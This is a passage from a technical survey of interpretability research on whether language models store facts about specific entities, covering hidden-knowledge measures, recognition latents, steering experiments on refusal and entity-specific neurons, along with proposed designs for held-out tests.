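All of these comparisons use the model's answers as the measure of what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on which answer the model happens to write. For a question $q$, take every pair made up of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible but incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Call this set of pairs $\Omega$, and let $S$ be any score for answers that uses information from the model. The model's knowledge, relative to that score, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

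$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)]$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

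| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Internal score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K_q$ is 3/8. The internal score ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, which gives 8/8. A user would almost always have read "BMW", and the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

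The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The internal score, from the classifier described earlier, beat the best external score for every model and every kind of question. The advantage averaged 40% but ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma, so one model's results do not reliably predict another's.

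A classifier can succeed for the wrong reasons, and one candidate here is that it merely learned to favour answers the model finds likely. The training data would have encouraged this, since the correct examples were the model's own first choices. But such a classifier would rank an answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts near the bottom. In 7.2% of questions, it ranked such an answer above every incorrect one, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. (The 9% mentioned earlier comes without this extra condition.)

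The hidden answers would have improved accuracy. It rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when the classifier picked the best of the sampled answers, and to 32.0% when the researchers also added the correct answer to the samples. The second gain isn't achievable in practice, because someone must already know the correct answer to add it. The classifier can't replace a gate for the same reason. A gate uses only the question, before any answer exists, but an auditor using the classifier on the goalkeeper would first have to find his real birthplace and some plausible wrong ones.

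### Encoded facts that a model cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without looking at activations. They propose that a model may be able to recall a seemingly hidden fact only in the right context, such as the original Wikipedia passage.

The difference between encoding and recall is largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Out of 1,000 rare facts, the model would therefore encode 945 and directly recall about 598. Of the roughly 402 it would fail to recall, about 347 (86%) would be facts it had encoded.

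Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly, in both directions, so some of the 347 are facts that the model can state in only one direction. That percentage also applies to one of the strongest models of its time. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, so most of its wrong answers reflected missing knowledge. At 27 billion parameters, the share was 23%. Most studies of gates use models between these two sizes, for which a wrong answer could reflect either missing knowledge or failed recall.

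Letting a model reason before it answers helps separate facts it has encoded but can't easily recall from facts it hasn't encoded. In models designed for reasoning, this recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. When its gate stays closed, a system could therefore let the model reason first and search only if that fails. Choosing when to do this would require a gate that distinguishes the two kinds of facts. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can't learn the difference, because its training labels put both kinds in the same category.

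### When "unknown" is the wrong label

Researchers commonly label an entity "unknown" when a model answers every question about it wrongly, as Ferrando and colleagues did. The work on hidden and encoded facts casts doubt on this label, because a model may store a fact and still answer wrongly. The label becomes less reliable with each added question, since each one covers another fact the model might store, and a single stored fact makes the label false.

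The figures from Gekhman and colleagues allow a rough calculation. In 56% of their questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and in 9% the classifier nevertheless ranked the correct answer first. So about 9/56, or 16%, of complete failures hid an answer that the model could identify. If a model fails completely on three facts about a footballer, and each has a 16% chance of being stored anyway, the chance that it stores at least one is

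$$1 - 0.84^3 \approx 0.41$$

The 41% figure depends on the three facts being independent, which they probably aren't, because a model whose training data never mentioned the footballer stores none of them. The true figure could be well below 41%, but not below the 16% for a single fact.

Such labels distort the evaluation of a gate in a predictable way. Suppose a gate detects storage perfectly and gives every stored entity the same high score. If a fraction $m$ of the "unknown" entities are in fact stored, the gate can't separate them from the "known" ones, and ties count half, so its AUROC is

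$$A = 1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

With $m = 0.4$, a perfect detector of stored facts scores only 0.80. A gate that detects only whether the model would answer correctly could score 1.0 on the same test, even though it gives weaker support for an entity-level claim.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the model more chances to show that it knows the "unknown" entities. They can use passages cut off before the answer, try several phrasings and let the model reason before it answers, then discard any entity for which it passes even one test. They could also train a small model from scratch on a corpus that omits certain people, which would ensure that it has no stored knowledge about them. Until then, "the model did not answer correctly" is a more accurate label than "unknown".

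### Signals tied to one fact

An entity's score is also a coarse measure because models often know some facts about an entity and not others, and a single score cannot be right about both. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B knew at least one attribute and lacked at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs, or about half.

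They therefore probed an entity together with a relation. The model is given "The director of the movie Inception is", and a linear probe on the last token predicts whether the fact is known or forgotten. The labels come from the model's output probabilities. A fact counts as known if more of the right answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most likely choices than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse holds. This standard is generous, since the model would hardly ever write a name it ranks 400th.

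On test data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. The signal appears before the answer, as a gate requires. Accuracy fell only slightly when the name was put in quotation marks (to about 80%) or an irrelevant sentence about a cat was added (to 79%). But it fell to 65% when three other facts about the same entity came before the statement. Facts about other entities lowered it less, to 75%. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal. Alternatively, facts about Inception may make the film seem better known in general, and the probe may have relied partly on this general impression. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

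Two shortcuts could also explain much of the 82%. If the model usually knows which country a city is in but rarely knows who wrote a song's lyrics, a rule that looks only at the relation will often be right. A rule could also look only at the entity, if other facts about that entity were in the training set. The data contain about four facts per entity, and in describing the 70/30 split, the researchers don't say whether they kept each entity's facts together. If they split the facts at random, about 97% of the test facts would concern an entity that also appeared in training.

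The 1,865 partly known entities could be used to avoid both problems. A stricter test would train the probe on some of them and test it on others, one relation at a time. For example, it would check whether the probe scores films whose directors the model can name above films whose directors it can't. A probe that passed would be detecting something about a specific fact. It would also give an auditor much more direct evidence than a score for the name does, because any one stored fact is enough to support an entity-level claim.

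### Why one closed question is a poor test

How well a gate for single facts works depends on which facts are chosen. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (whose measure, NameRank, dates from July 2026) notes that a model may recognize someone through one fact and fail a question about another. A model might know that a goalkeeper once saved three penalties in a cup final but not where he was born, so a test that asked only about his birthplace would classify him as unknown.

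This happens more often when the model's knowledge is patchier. If a researcher has ten facts about the goalkeeper and the model knows two of them, one randomly chosen question has an 80% chance of missing both, and three different questions still have a 47% chance. The problem is worst for obscure people, because a model probably knows only a fact or two about them. Entity-level claims are also most in doubt for these people.

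NameRank instead uses one open question. It gives the name and a short description, such as a profession and an employer, and asks the model to tell what it knows or to reply "unknown". A second model then checks for at least one specific, correct fact that goes beyond the description. The study put this question to 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, and the NameRank of an entity is the share of models that pass. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses hardly matter. (Invented papers reached 0.06, because a descriptive title gives away some of the content.)

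An open question accepts any correct fact about a person, but a model will still fail if the name alone isn't enough for it to recall a fact it stores. Open questions are therefore good for confirming that a model stores something about a person, but no better than other questions for showing that it stores nothing. Using them to label a probe's training data would make the positive examples more trustworthy but leave the negative ones in doubt.

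The study also asked the models which of two entities they recognized better. Their choices agreed well with average recognition across the 36 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. But an individual model's choices followed how widely known a name was in general (about 0.6) and had almost no relation to that model's own record of recognizing entities (about 0). Models from three developers agreed with one another at 0.90. These are stated judgements, and a probe on activations might do better. Still, a gate could likewise look excellent when researchers average over many entities and models, yet reflect only general fame.

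The study's list of all 103 medallists from a 2009 Chinese programming olympiad would make a good test of this, because their descriptions differ in little besides school and medal. About two of the 36 models could give a specific fact about the median gold medallist, and none could for the median bronze medallist. A gate could not use the domain or the form of the question to predict which medallists a given model recognizes. General fame would also help less than usual, since hardly any of them are famous. Any one model would recognize only a handful of the 103, so a researcher would need to combine the lists from many such contests to get enough positive cases.

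## Recognition features and neurons tied to one entity

A gate's score can agree with a model's answers even if the model doesn't use what the gate measures. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing an activation and checking how the answers change. Two such experiments support very different claims. In one, strengthening an internal feature makes a model refuse questions about almost any entity, however famous. In the other, suppressing a single neuron makes a model lose its facts about Barack Obama but not those about Donald Trump.

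### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features of the first kind with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the residual stream as a sum of a few directions, chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a latent, and any given latent is inactive on most inputs. Training uses no labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

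They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and used Gemma 2 2B's answers to pick out known ones (at least two correct attributes) and unknown ones (none). At the last token of each name, they recorded which latents were active and gave every latent a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities in that group on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on 70 of 100 known films and 5 of 100 unknown ones scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

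The search ranked each latent by its worst score across the four entity types, to find latents that work for all of them. A latent with scores of 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 would rank above one that scored 0.95 on players but 0.10 on cities. For each model, the search found one "known" latent and one "unknown" latent, both from the middle layers or later. In Gemma 2 2B, the known latent is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the unknown latent on the made-up "20 Angry Men".

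These latents detect more than a stored-fact context, because their activations differ between two films placed in the same sentence. But the ranking rule is designed to favour signals that are the same for a film, a city and a basketball player, so an active "known" latent can't indicate what the model stores about any of them.

One check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These songs are nearly ideal negative examples from the same domain because the models can't have facts about them, although a few titles may match those of older songs.

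| Model | Known latent active | Unknown latent active |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

A gate that opened whenever the unknown latent was inactive would open for 47% of these songs in Gemma 2 2B. A gate that opened only when the known latent was active would open for 6% in that model and 22% in the larger Gemma. Suppose that the known latent is active on 70% of the songs a model stores, and that the model stores one in ten of the songs people ask about. Then the smaller Gemma would store 56% of the songs that activate the latent, and the larger one would store 26%.

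The latents might also respond to how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations close to zero. The highest for any latent in the three models was 0.067. But the known latent with that correlation is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so it could hardly correlate strongly with anything measured over all tokens. If the latent were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it is active are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Comparing only names would be a better test.

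### What discarding the middle cases does

Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right. These are some of the most important cases for an entity-level claim, which requires only one stored fact. The one correct answer could be that fact or a lucky guess at something easy, such as a song's genre.

Leaving them out raises the separation score. In the film example, suppose the latent is also active on 35 of 100 additional films with one correct attribute. If those films count as stored, the latent is active on 105 of 200 stored films and its score falls from 0.65 to 0.475. If they count as unstored, it is active on 40 of 200 unstored films and the score falls to 0.50.

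Using clean examples makes sense for finding a latent, which was the study's purpose. But the resulting score overstates how well a gate would work, because a gate must classify every entity that users mention. Discarding the less clear examples probably also widens the gap in fame between the two groups, which makes it harder to distinguish stored facts from familiarity.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

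To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

The researchers added each direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, "Wilson Brown", whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

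They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known direction did not reduce refusals.

The directions affect attention as well as the wording of a refusal. Some attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown direction made these heads attend less to the name, and adding the known direction made them attend more. This could change how well the model retrieves a fact, but more attention to "Wilson Brown" can't produce a correct birthplace if the model doesn't store one.

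### Steering Gemma-4 by degrees

Brzezinka used the 126 athletes from his first study in a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B, which often refuses questions about people. He computed a single familiarity direction at layer 30 by subtracting the average activations for the 84 obscure and invented athletes from the average for the 42 famous ones. He then added or subtracted this direction at every token while the model answered, using 13 strengths.

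| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered towards familiar | Steered towards unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

The refusal rate for the obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. The added vector, calculated from Brzezinka's formula, was about 13% as long as the residual stream vector in the "familiar" column and 39% in the "unfamiliar" column. Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Random vectors of the same length as Brzezinka's never caused a refusal in Polish and garbled much or all of the output, so the vector's length alone doesn't explain the effect.

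The direction affects whether Gemma refuses, but these results are not evidence that the model stores facts about an entity. Steering can make the model refuse to discuss Robert Lewandowski, but it doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model stored about him is still there. Steering can also make it describe Roman Lewandowicz, who doesn't exist, without giving it any facts about him. Under this steering, a gate that read the direction would close for Lewandowski and open for Lewandowicz.

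The obscure athletes are real, so Gemma may store facts about them even when it refuses to answer. Brzezinka counted every coherent answer about them as invented without checking whether any details were true. If steered answers gave correct clubs and birth years more often than chance, that would be evidence that Gemma had stored knowledge about these athletes despite its refusals.

A second direction, at layer 44, came from comparing refused with answered questions. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing along it didn't change the rate for famous ones. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so Gemma's refusals don't depend on familiarity alone.

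Brzezinka measured the steering effects on the same athletes he used to compute the directions, so his estimates may be somewhat too large. On held-out athletes, a familiarity direction computed from the others separated famous from unfamiliar names about as well as before (AUROC 0.800 versus 0.802). He did not repeat the steering on held-out athletes.

### Whether the model uses the feature at normal strength

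Steering can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on real prompts, and the model may then behave in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents at values that occur naturally:

1. Pair a question about an unknown entity with a matching question about a known one.
2. Record the latent's value on the unknown entity.
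3. Run the question about the known entity with the latent set to that value.
4. Divide the resulting rise in refusals by the normal difference in refusals between the two kinds of question.

Suppose the model refuses 10% of questions about known entities and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If the copied value raises refusals on the known entities to 13%, the latent accounts for 3 points of the 60-point difference, or 5%.

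Che and Li confirmed that the unknown latent separates the two groups and strongly steers refusals. But at natural values, either latent reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference. A separately fitted refusal direction had an effect at natural strength, so the test can detect such effects.

Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown direction from the weights, which affects every layer and token, while Che and Li altered one latent at the name. The two results are compatible because the model may use information along this direction in many places, with the latent at the name contributing little by itself.

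In another test, which bears more directly on stored facts, Che and Li found that the model answered questions about an entity more accurately when the prompt used its common name than when it used a rare alias. Copying the known latent's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt made the alias look "known" but did not recover the lost accuracy, even though the model stored the facts in both cases.

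A gate can still be accurate if the model barely uses the feature that the gate measures. But in that case, the steering experiments add no evidence that an open gate means the model has stored knowledge about the entity.

### Familiar names without the answer

Anthropic's researchers also traced which features strengthen or suppress the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, while known names suppress it. For Michael Jordan, a group of features specific to him activates the more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers artificially strengthened these general features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

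The same path can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of these features were active, and the model's response was that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

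The gate may well correctly indicate that the model stores something about Karpathy, since the model apparently associated him with deep learning and guessed a famous paper in that field. But the gate would be wrong as a signal that the model can answer this question, and a router would have needed to search.

These experiments also used intervention strengths that were high compared with the features' normal values, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. The researchers believe they found only part of the mechanism. In that part, anything specific to Jordan is in the features that feed the gate. The known-entity features are active for many people, so an auditor interested in one person would learn more from those upstream features.

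### Finding a neuron for one entity

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* searches for such entity-specific activity in single MLP neurons, which it calls entity cells. The name refers to an old neuroscience hypothesis that a brain might have a cell for each familiar person, such as one's grandmother. The main model is Qwen2.5-7B, which has about half a million MLP neurons in 28 layers. The study's 200 entities are mostly famous people, places and films, taken from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata.

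To find the cell for Donald Trump, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each neuron's score is

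$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

so a neuron scores highly if it responds both strongly and consistently. With values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 121. With values of 1 and 21, the mean is the same but the score is only 12.1. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

For 99% of the entities, this neuron was in the first six layers. But the ranking is fragile because the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 906, far above the first neuron, although the two values could be close by chance. Some such coincidences are likely among half a million neurons.

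A high score therefore needs support from an intervention. Dai and colleagues had earlier looked for "knowledge neurons" tied to single facts. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), switching such neurons off made the correct answer more likely in 17 of 20 prompts. Copying their activations between prompts about different countries did not change the model's answer for any of the five capitals tested. Many of the supposed knowledge neurons were general routing neurons that recurred across unrelated facts.

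### Removing and restoring facts about one entity

The entity cells did much better. The researchers suppressed each cell by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the activation has the opposite sign and three times its original size. When they suppressed the Obama cell, recall about Obama fell to 0.12, where 1 is normal recall, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test that required a substantial loss for the matching entity without general damage to the model.

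The researchers then tried the reverse on these 131 entities, replacing the name in each question with a placeholder:

1. Ask "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. Set the activations at X to their average over many entities, so that the model treats X as some entity but no particular one.
3. Set the Obama cell to a value based on prompts that name Obama.
4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

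The model passed this check on 109 of 262 questions when the prompt included the real name. Of those 109, it passed 63.3% with the right cell activated and 1.8% (two questions) with either another entity's cell or no cell activated.

This is strong evidence that the model stores knowledge about the entities that passed. Neither Obama's name nor his wife's was in the prompt, so the answer had to come from the weights, and the wrong-cell control makes a lucky guess unlikely. But a single neuron can't contain everything the model stores about Obama. The researchers describe the cells as access points that help later layers retrieve facts stored elsewhere.

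The steering strengths are a weakness in both experiments. A factor of −3 is unnatural for a neuron that is normally positive on Obama's name. In the placeholder test, the researchers exaggerated the cell's difference from the average entity by factors from 1 to 200 and reported the best factor for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Che and Li's objection to steering applies here too, although it is less damaging to a claim about storage. Steering with unnatural values might activate a path the model doesn't normally use, but it still couldn't retrieve the right spouse if the weights didn't contain her name.

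Another possible explanation for the effect of suppression is that the cell helps the model read the name, and without it the model loses track of whom the question is about. The researchers could have tested this by putting a new fact about Obama in the prompt and checking whether the model could still repeat it with the cell suppressed. If it couldn't, the damage would not be specific to stored knowledge.

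### Names, variants and other models

The cells depend less on exact spelling than the recognition latents do. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. In contrast, Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", although the user probably means Michael Jordan, about whom the model has many facts.

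However, the cells don't always distinguish between entities. The published list assigns the same neuron to Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, to Japan and the Empire of Japan, and to Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the neurons at the last token of the name, so the final word may sometimes determine the result. Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so it doesn't always. A gate based on the Madrid neuron could open for the club even if the model stored facts only about the city.

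Many very famous entities, including Mark Twain, George Washington and Chicago, also have no cell that passed. A model of this size almost certainly stores facts about all three, so the lack of a passing cell is poor evidence that the model stores nothing about an entity.

Results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table shows how many of the same 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed a placeholder test in which the researchers could activate up to five neurons.

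| Model | Passed suppression | Passed both | Share of all 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also reduced recall about the control entity. These models may spread an entity's identity over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. The researchers suggest that differences in training data may also contribute.

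### An entity nobody has localized

The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B supports the entity-level claim about as well as any evidence from inside a model does. It would also make a precise gate, opening for Obama and staying closed for most other people. But a threshold on that neuron can't show whether the model stores knowledge about the obscure goalkeeper. The recognition latents do work on new names, but they only separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so their response to the goalkeeper isn't specific to that person.

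An auditor who already has the goalkeeper's name could run the search again for him. Working back from a recognition circuit to a list of names is a separate and harder task. Some neuron must always have the highest score, so the search would return one for Roman Lewandowicz too. Because the study included no invented or unstored people, nobody knows how their best scores compare with those of stored entities.

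The suppression test would help only if the model already answers questions about the goalkeeper correctly, since otherwise there is no recall to suppress. In that case, the auditor already has good evidence for the entity-level claim without looking at any neuron. The placeholder results have the same limitation, because they cover only the 109 questions that the model could answer from the name. Testing the cells on the other 153 questions would be more informative. If activating a cell produced correct answers that the name did not, and activating a wrong cell produced none, the test would reveal stored facts that ordinary questions miss.

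Entity cells could be more useful for checking whether a developer has removed facts about someone. Ordinary instruction training left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B, so a cell found before the removal might still work afterwards. The auditor could activate the goalkeeper's old cell at a placeholder and ask for his club. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the fact had survived, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that it was gone, because the removal might have cut the link between the cell and the fact while leaving the fact in the weights.

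## Recovering held-out entities in ordinary language

Nobody has localized the obscure goalkeeper inside a model, so developers have to tune any gate for him on other people. The direct test is to tune the gate on some of the entities a model stores, then ask about other entities in ordinary sentences and check whether the gate separates stored entities from unstored ones in the same domain. No published study appears to have run this test in full, though several have run parts of it.

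### What the test would measure

Invented people make the best subjects because the researcher decides what the model stores about them:

1. Write short biographies of 400 invented goalkeepers, pick 200 at random, and train the model on those 200 biographies only.
2. Check that the model can complete sentences from the biographies it trained on.
3. Tune the gate, including its layer and threshold, on 100 stored and 100 unstored goalkeepers.
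4. Run the gate on the other 200, using sentences that appear in neither the biographies nor the tuning prompts, such as "My uncle swears he saw Marek Dolniak save two penalties in one match. Where is Dolniak from?"
5. Let the model answer the same questions, and compare its answers with the biographies, including the ones it never trained on.

The results cover three separate questions. The first is whether the gate distinguishes kinds of request, opening for questions about goalkeepers but not for requests to shorten a paragraph. The second is whether it distinguishes entities, scoring stored goalkeepers above unstored ones. The third is whether the model then gives correct facts about the goalkeepers the gate accepts.

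The entity-level claim depends on the AUROC for stored against unstored goalkeepers. If the gate has no information about them, the standard error of this score for $n_1$ stored and $n_2$ unstored entities is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

With 100 in each group, the standard error is 0.041, so a useless gate would usually score somewhere between 0.42 and 0.58.

Flagging the right entities doesn't guarantee correct answers. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, probes could separate real names from invented ones in the larger Pythia models, but the models still strongly favored a specific place when completing a sentence about an invented person, even when the researchers offered a vaguer, correct answer.

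### Real entities that a model has not stored

Real entities that a model does not store are harder to find than invented ones. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text generated from a fixed set of seed articles, and it shows one way to choose such entities. The researchers took 500 entities from the seed articles and 600 from other articles, and matched the two groups on type and page views (medians of 213 and 186 views a day).

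Only 302 of the 600 held-out entities had titles that never appeared in the training text. The model may therefore have learned something about many of the others, even though their articles were not seed articles. An auditor would need to search the whole training text before concluding that the model stores nothing about any of these entities.

The study measured whether models declined to answer, so it did not test an activation-based gate. One model declined for 67% of the 600 entities, and another declined for 7% of the same entities. Refusals evidently depend on much more than which entities the researchers left out.

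Brzezinka did test probes on held-out names, but only against invented ones.

### The nearest published experiment

The training-order experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues comes closest to the direct test. Its main results compare early batches with late ones, but the direct test could be run on the copies of the model saved partway through training. For example, the copy saved after the third stage had been trained on three of the six batches but not on the other three.

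Researchers could tune a probe on 80% of the aliases in this saved model and test it on the other 20%, labeling each alias "trained on" or "not trained on". Each group would have about 1,600 test aliases, so a useless gate would usually score between 0.48 and 0.52. The published results for these saved models are only batch averages.

Such a probe would probably do fairly well, since those averages did separate seen from never-seen batches. The training-order signal also didn't depend on repeating the same sentences, because the probes did just as well when the model was trained once on 20 different examples about each person instead of five times on four examples. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a two-stage model to name the stage in which an alias had appeared, and it was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of that extra training.

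The test would still not cover ordinary language. The researchers had four questions that the model was not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf stand for?", but each probing experiment used only one of them, so the probe was tuned and tested on the same wording. A stricter version would tune the probe on one question and test it on the other three, then on longer sentences that mention the alias in passing.

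### Written facts and new questions

In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording affects newly stored facts. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and attached two large tables of memory entries. At each token, the memory uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries, and a shared readout turns those entries into a contribution to the residual stream.

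They wrote 50 synthetic facts into this memory, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380", and kept 50 similar facts about other entities as unwritten controls. Some versions changed only the table entries, while others also trained the shared readout. Half of the versions were "anchored", meaning that a penalty discouraged changes to the memory's output on ordinary text.

The table gives the percentage of 50 prompts answered correctly, averaged over three training runs. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words. All the figures were zero before the facts were written.

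| Entities and prompt | What the output contains | Entries only | Entries only, anchored | Entries and readout | Entries and readout, anchored |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Written, trained sentence | Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Written, new question | Correct answer | 5.3 | 5.3 | 28.7 | 22.0 |
| Unwritten, sentence form | Correct answer | 29.3 | 29.3 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Unwritten, sentence form | A written entity's answer | 68.7 | 68.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
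| Unwritten, new question | Correct answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Unwritten, new question | A written entity's answer | 4.0 | 4.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 |

The perfect result in the first row is weak evidence that a user could get the facts out. With the entries-only memory, the model correctly completed every training sentence, including "Altherion was founded in the year", but it answered only two or three of the 50 questions correctly.

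Controls are necessary because the model correctly completed up to 29.3% of the sentences about unwritten entities, even though it had no way to learn these answers. It probably did so because 35 of the 50 unwritten entities shared an answer with a written one. A rule that always gave the relation's most common answer among the written entities would be right for 26% of the unwritten entities and 38% of the written ones. Jang and colleagues reduced this problem by using two sets of invented capitals in which no capital in one set had the same first token as a capital in the other.

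Strict scoring would have hidden the readout's effect. It required an answer to match the expected words exactly, and no version answered any question correctly by that standard. But when the researchers put the right fact into the original GPT-2's prompt, 49 of its 50 answers contained the correct words and only two passed. One model with a trained readout wrote "Cindervale is the capital of the province of Elmark", which is correct but fails because the expected answer was just the province.

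Looser scoring has the opposite weakness, because it can count an answer as correct even when the model did not retrieve it for that entity. Training the readout raised both the rate of correct answers about written entities, to 28.7%, and the rate at which questions about unwritten entities drew some written entity's answer, to 31.3%. The model may just have become more likely to give a familiar answer. Gao and colleagues caution against subtracting one rate from the other, and conclude that the higher score alone does not establish retrieval for specific entities.

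A rough calculation suggests that some of the recovery was entity-specific. The two figures for unwritten entities imply that the unanchored model with a trained readout named a written answer for at most about 39% of them. If it did so equally often for written entities and always picked the relation's most common answer, it would be right about 0.39 × 0.38 ≈ 15% of the time, roughly half of the observed 28.7%. The assumption of equal rates could easily be wrong, since training may make a model more likely to name an answer for entities it was trained on. Comparing each output with the answers of other written entities in the same relation would be a better test.

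### A gate that detects only the sentence form

Gao and colleagues also checked which memory entries the model looks up at the last token of each prompt. Training had changed all of these entries for the 100 prompts in sentence form, but none of them for the 100 questions.

Half the prompts were about stored entities and half about unstored ones. A gate that opened whenever the last token led to changed entries would open for every entity in sentence form, whether or not it was stored, and for none in question form. Its AUROC for distinguishing stored from unstored entities would be exactly 0.5 for both forms.

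This happens because the same prompt ends in "in the year" whether it is about Altherion or any other entity, and the questions all end in "Answer:". Neither ending includes the name, so the memory can't look up different entries for different entities at that position. Information about the name can still reach the output from earlier tokens, so this result applies to the gate described here, not to every gate on the same model.

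### Listing the names a model recognizes

Another approach is to search for every input that would open a gate, instead of choosing names and testing the gate on them. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, an unreviewed 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt at this with GPT-2 Small.

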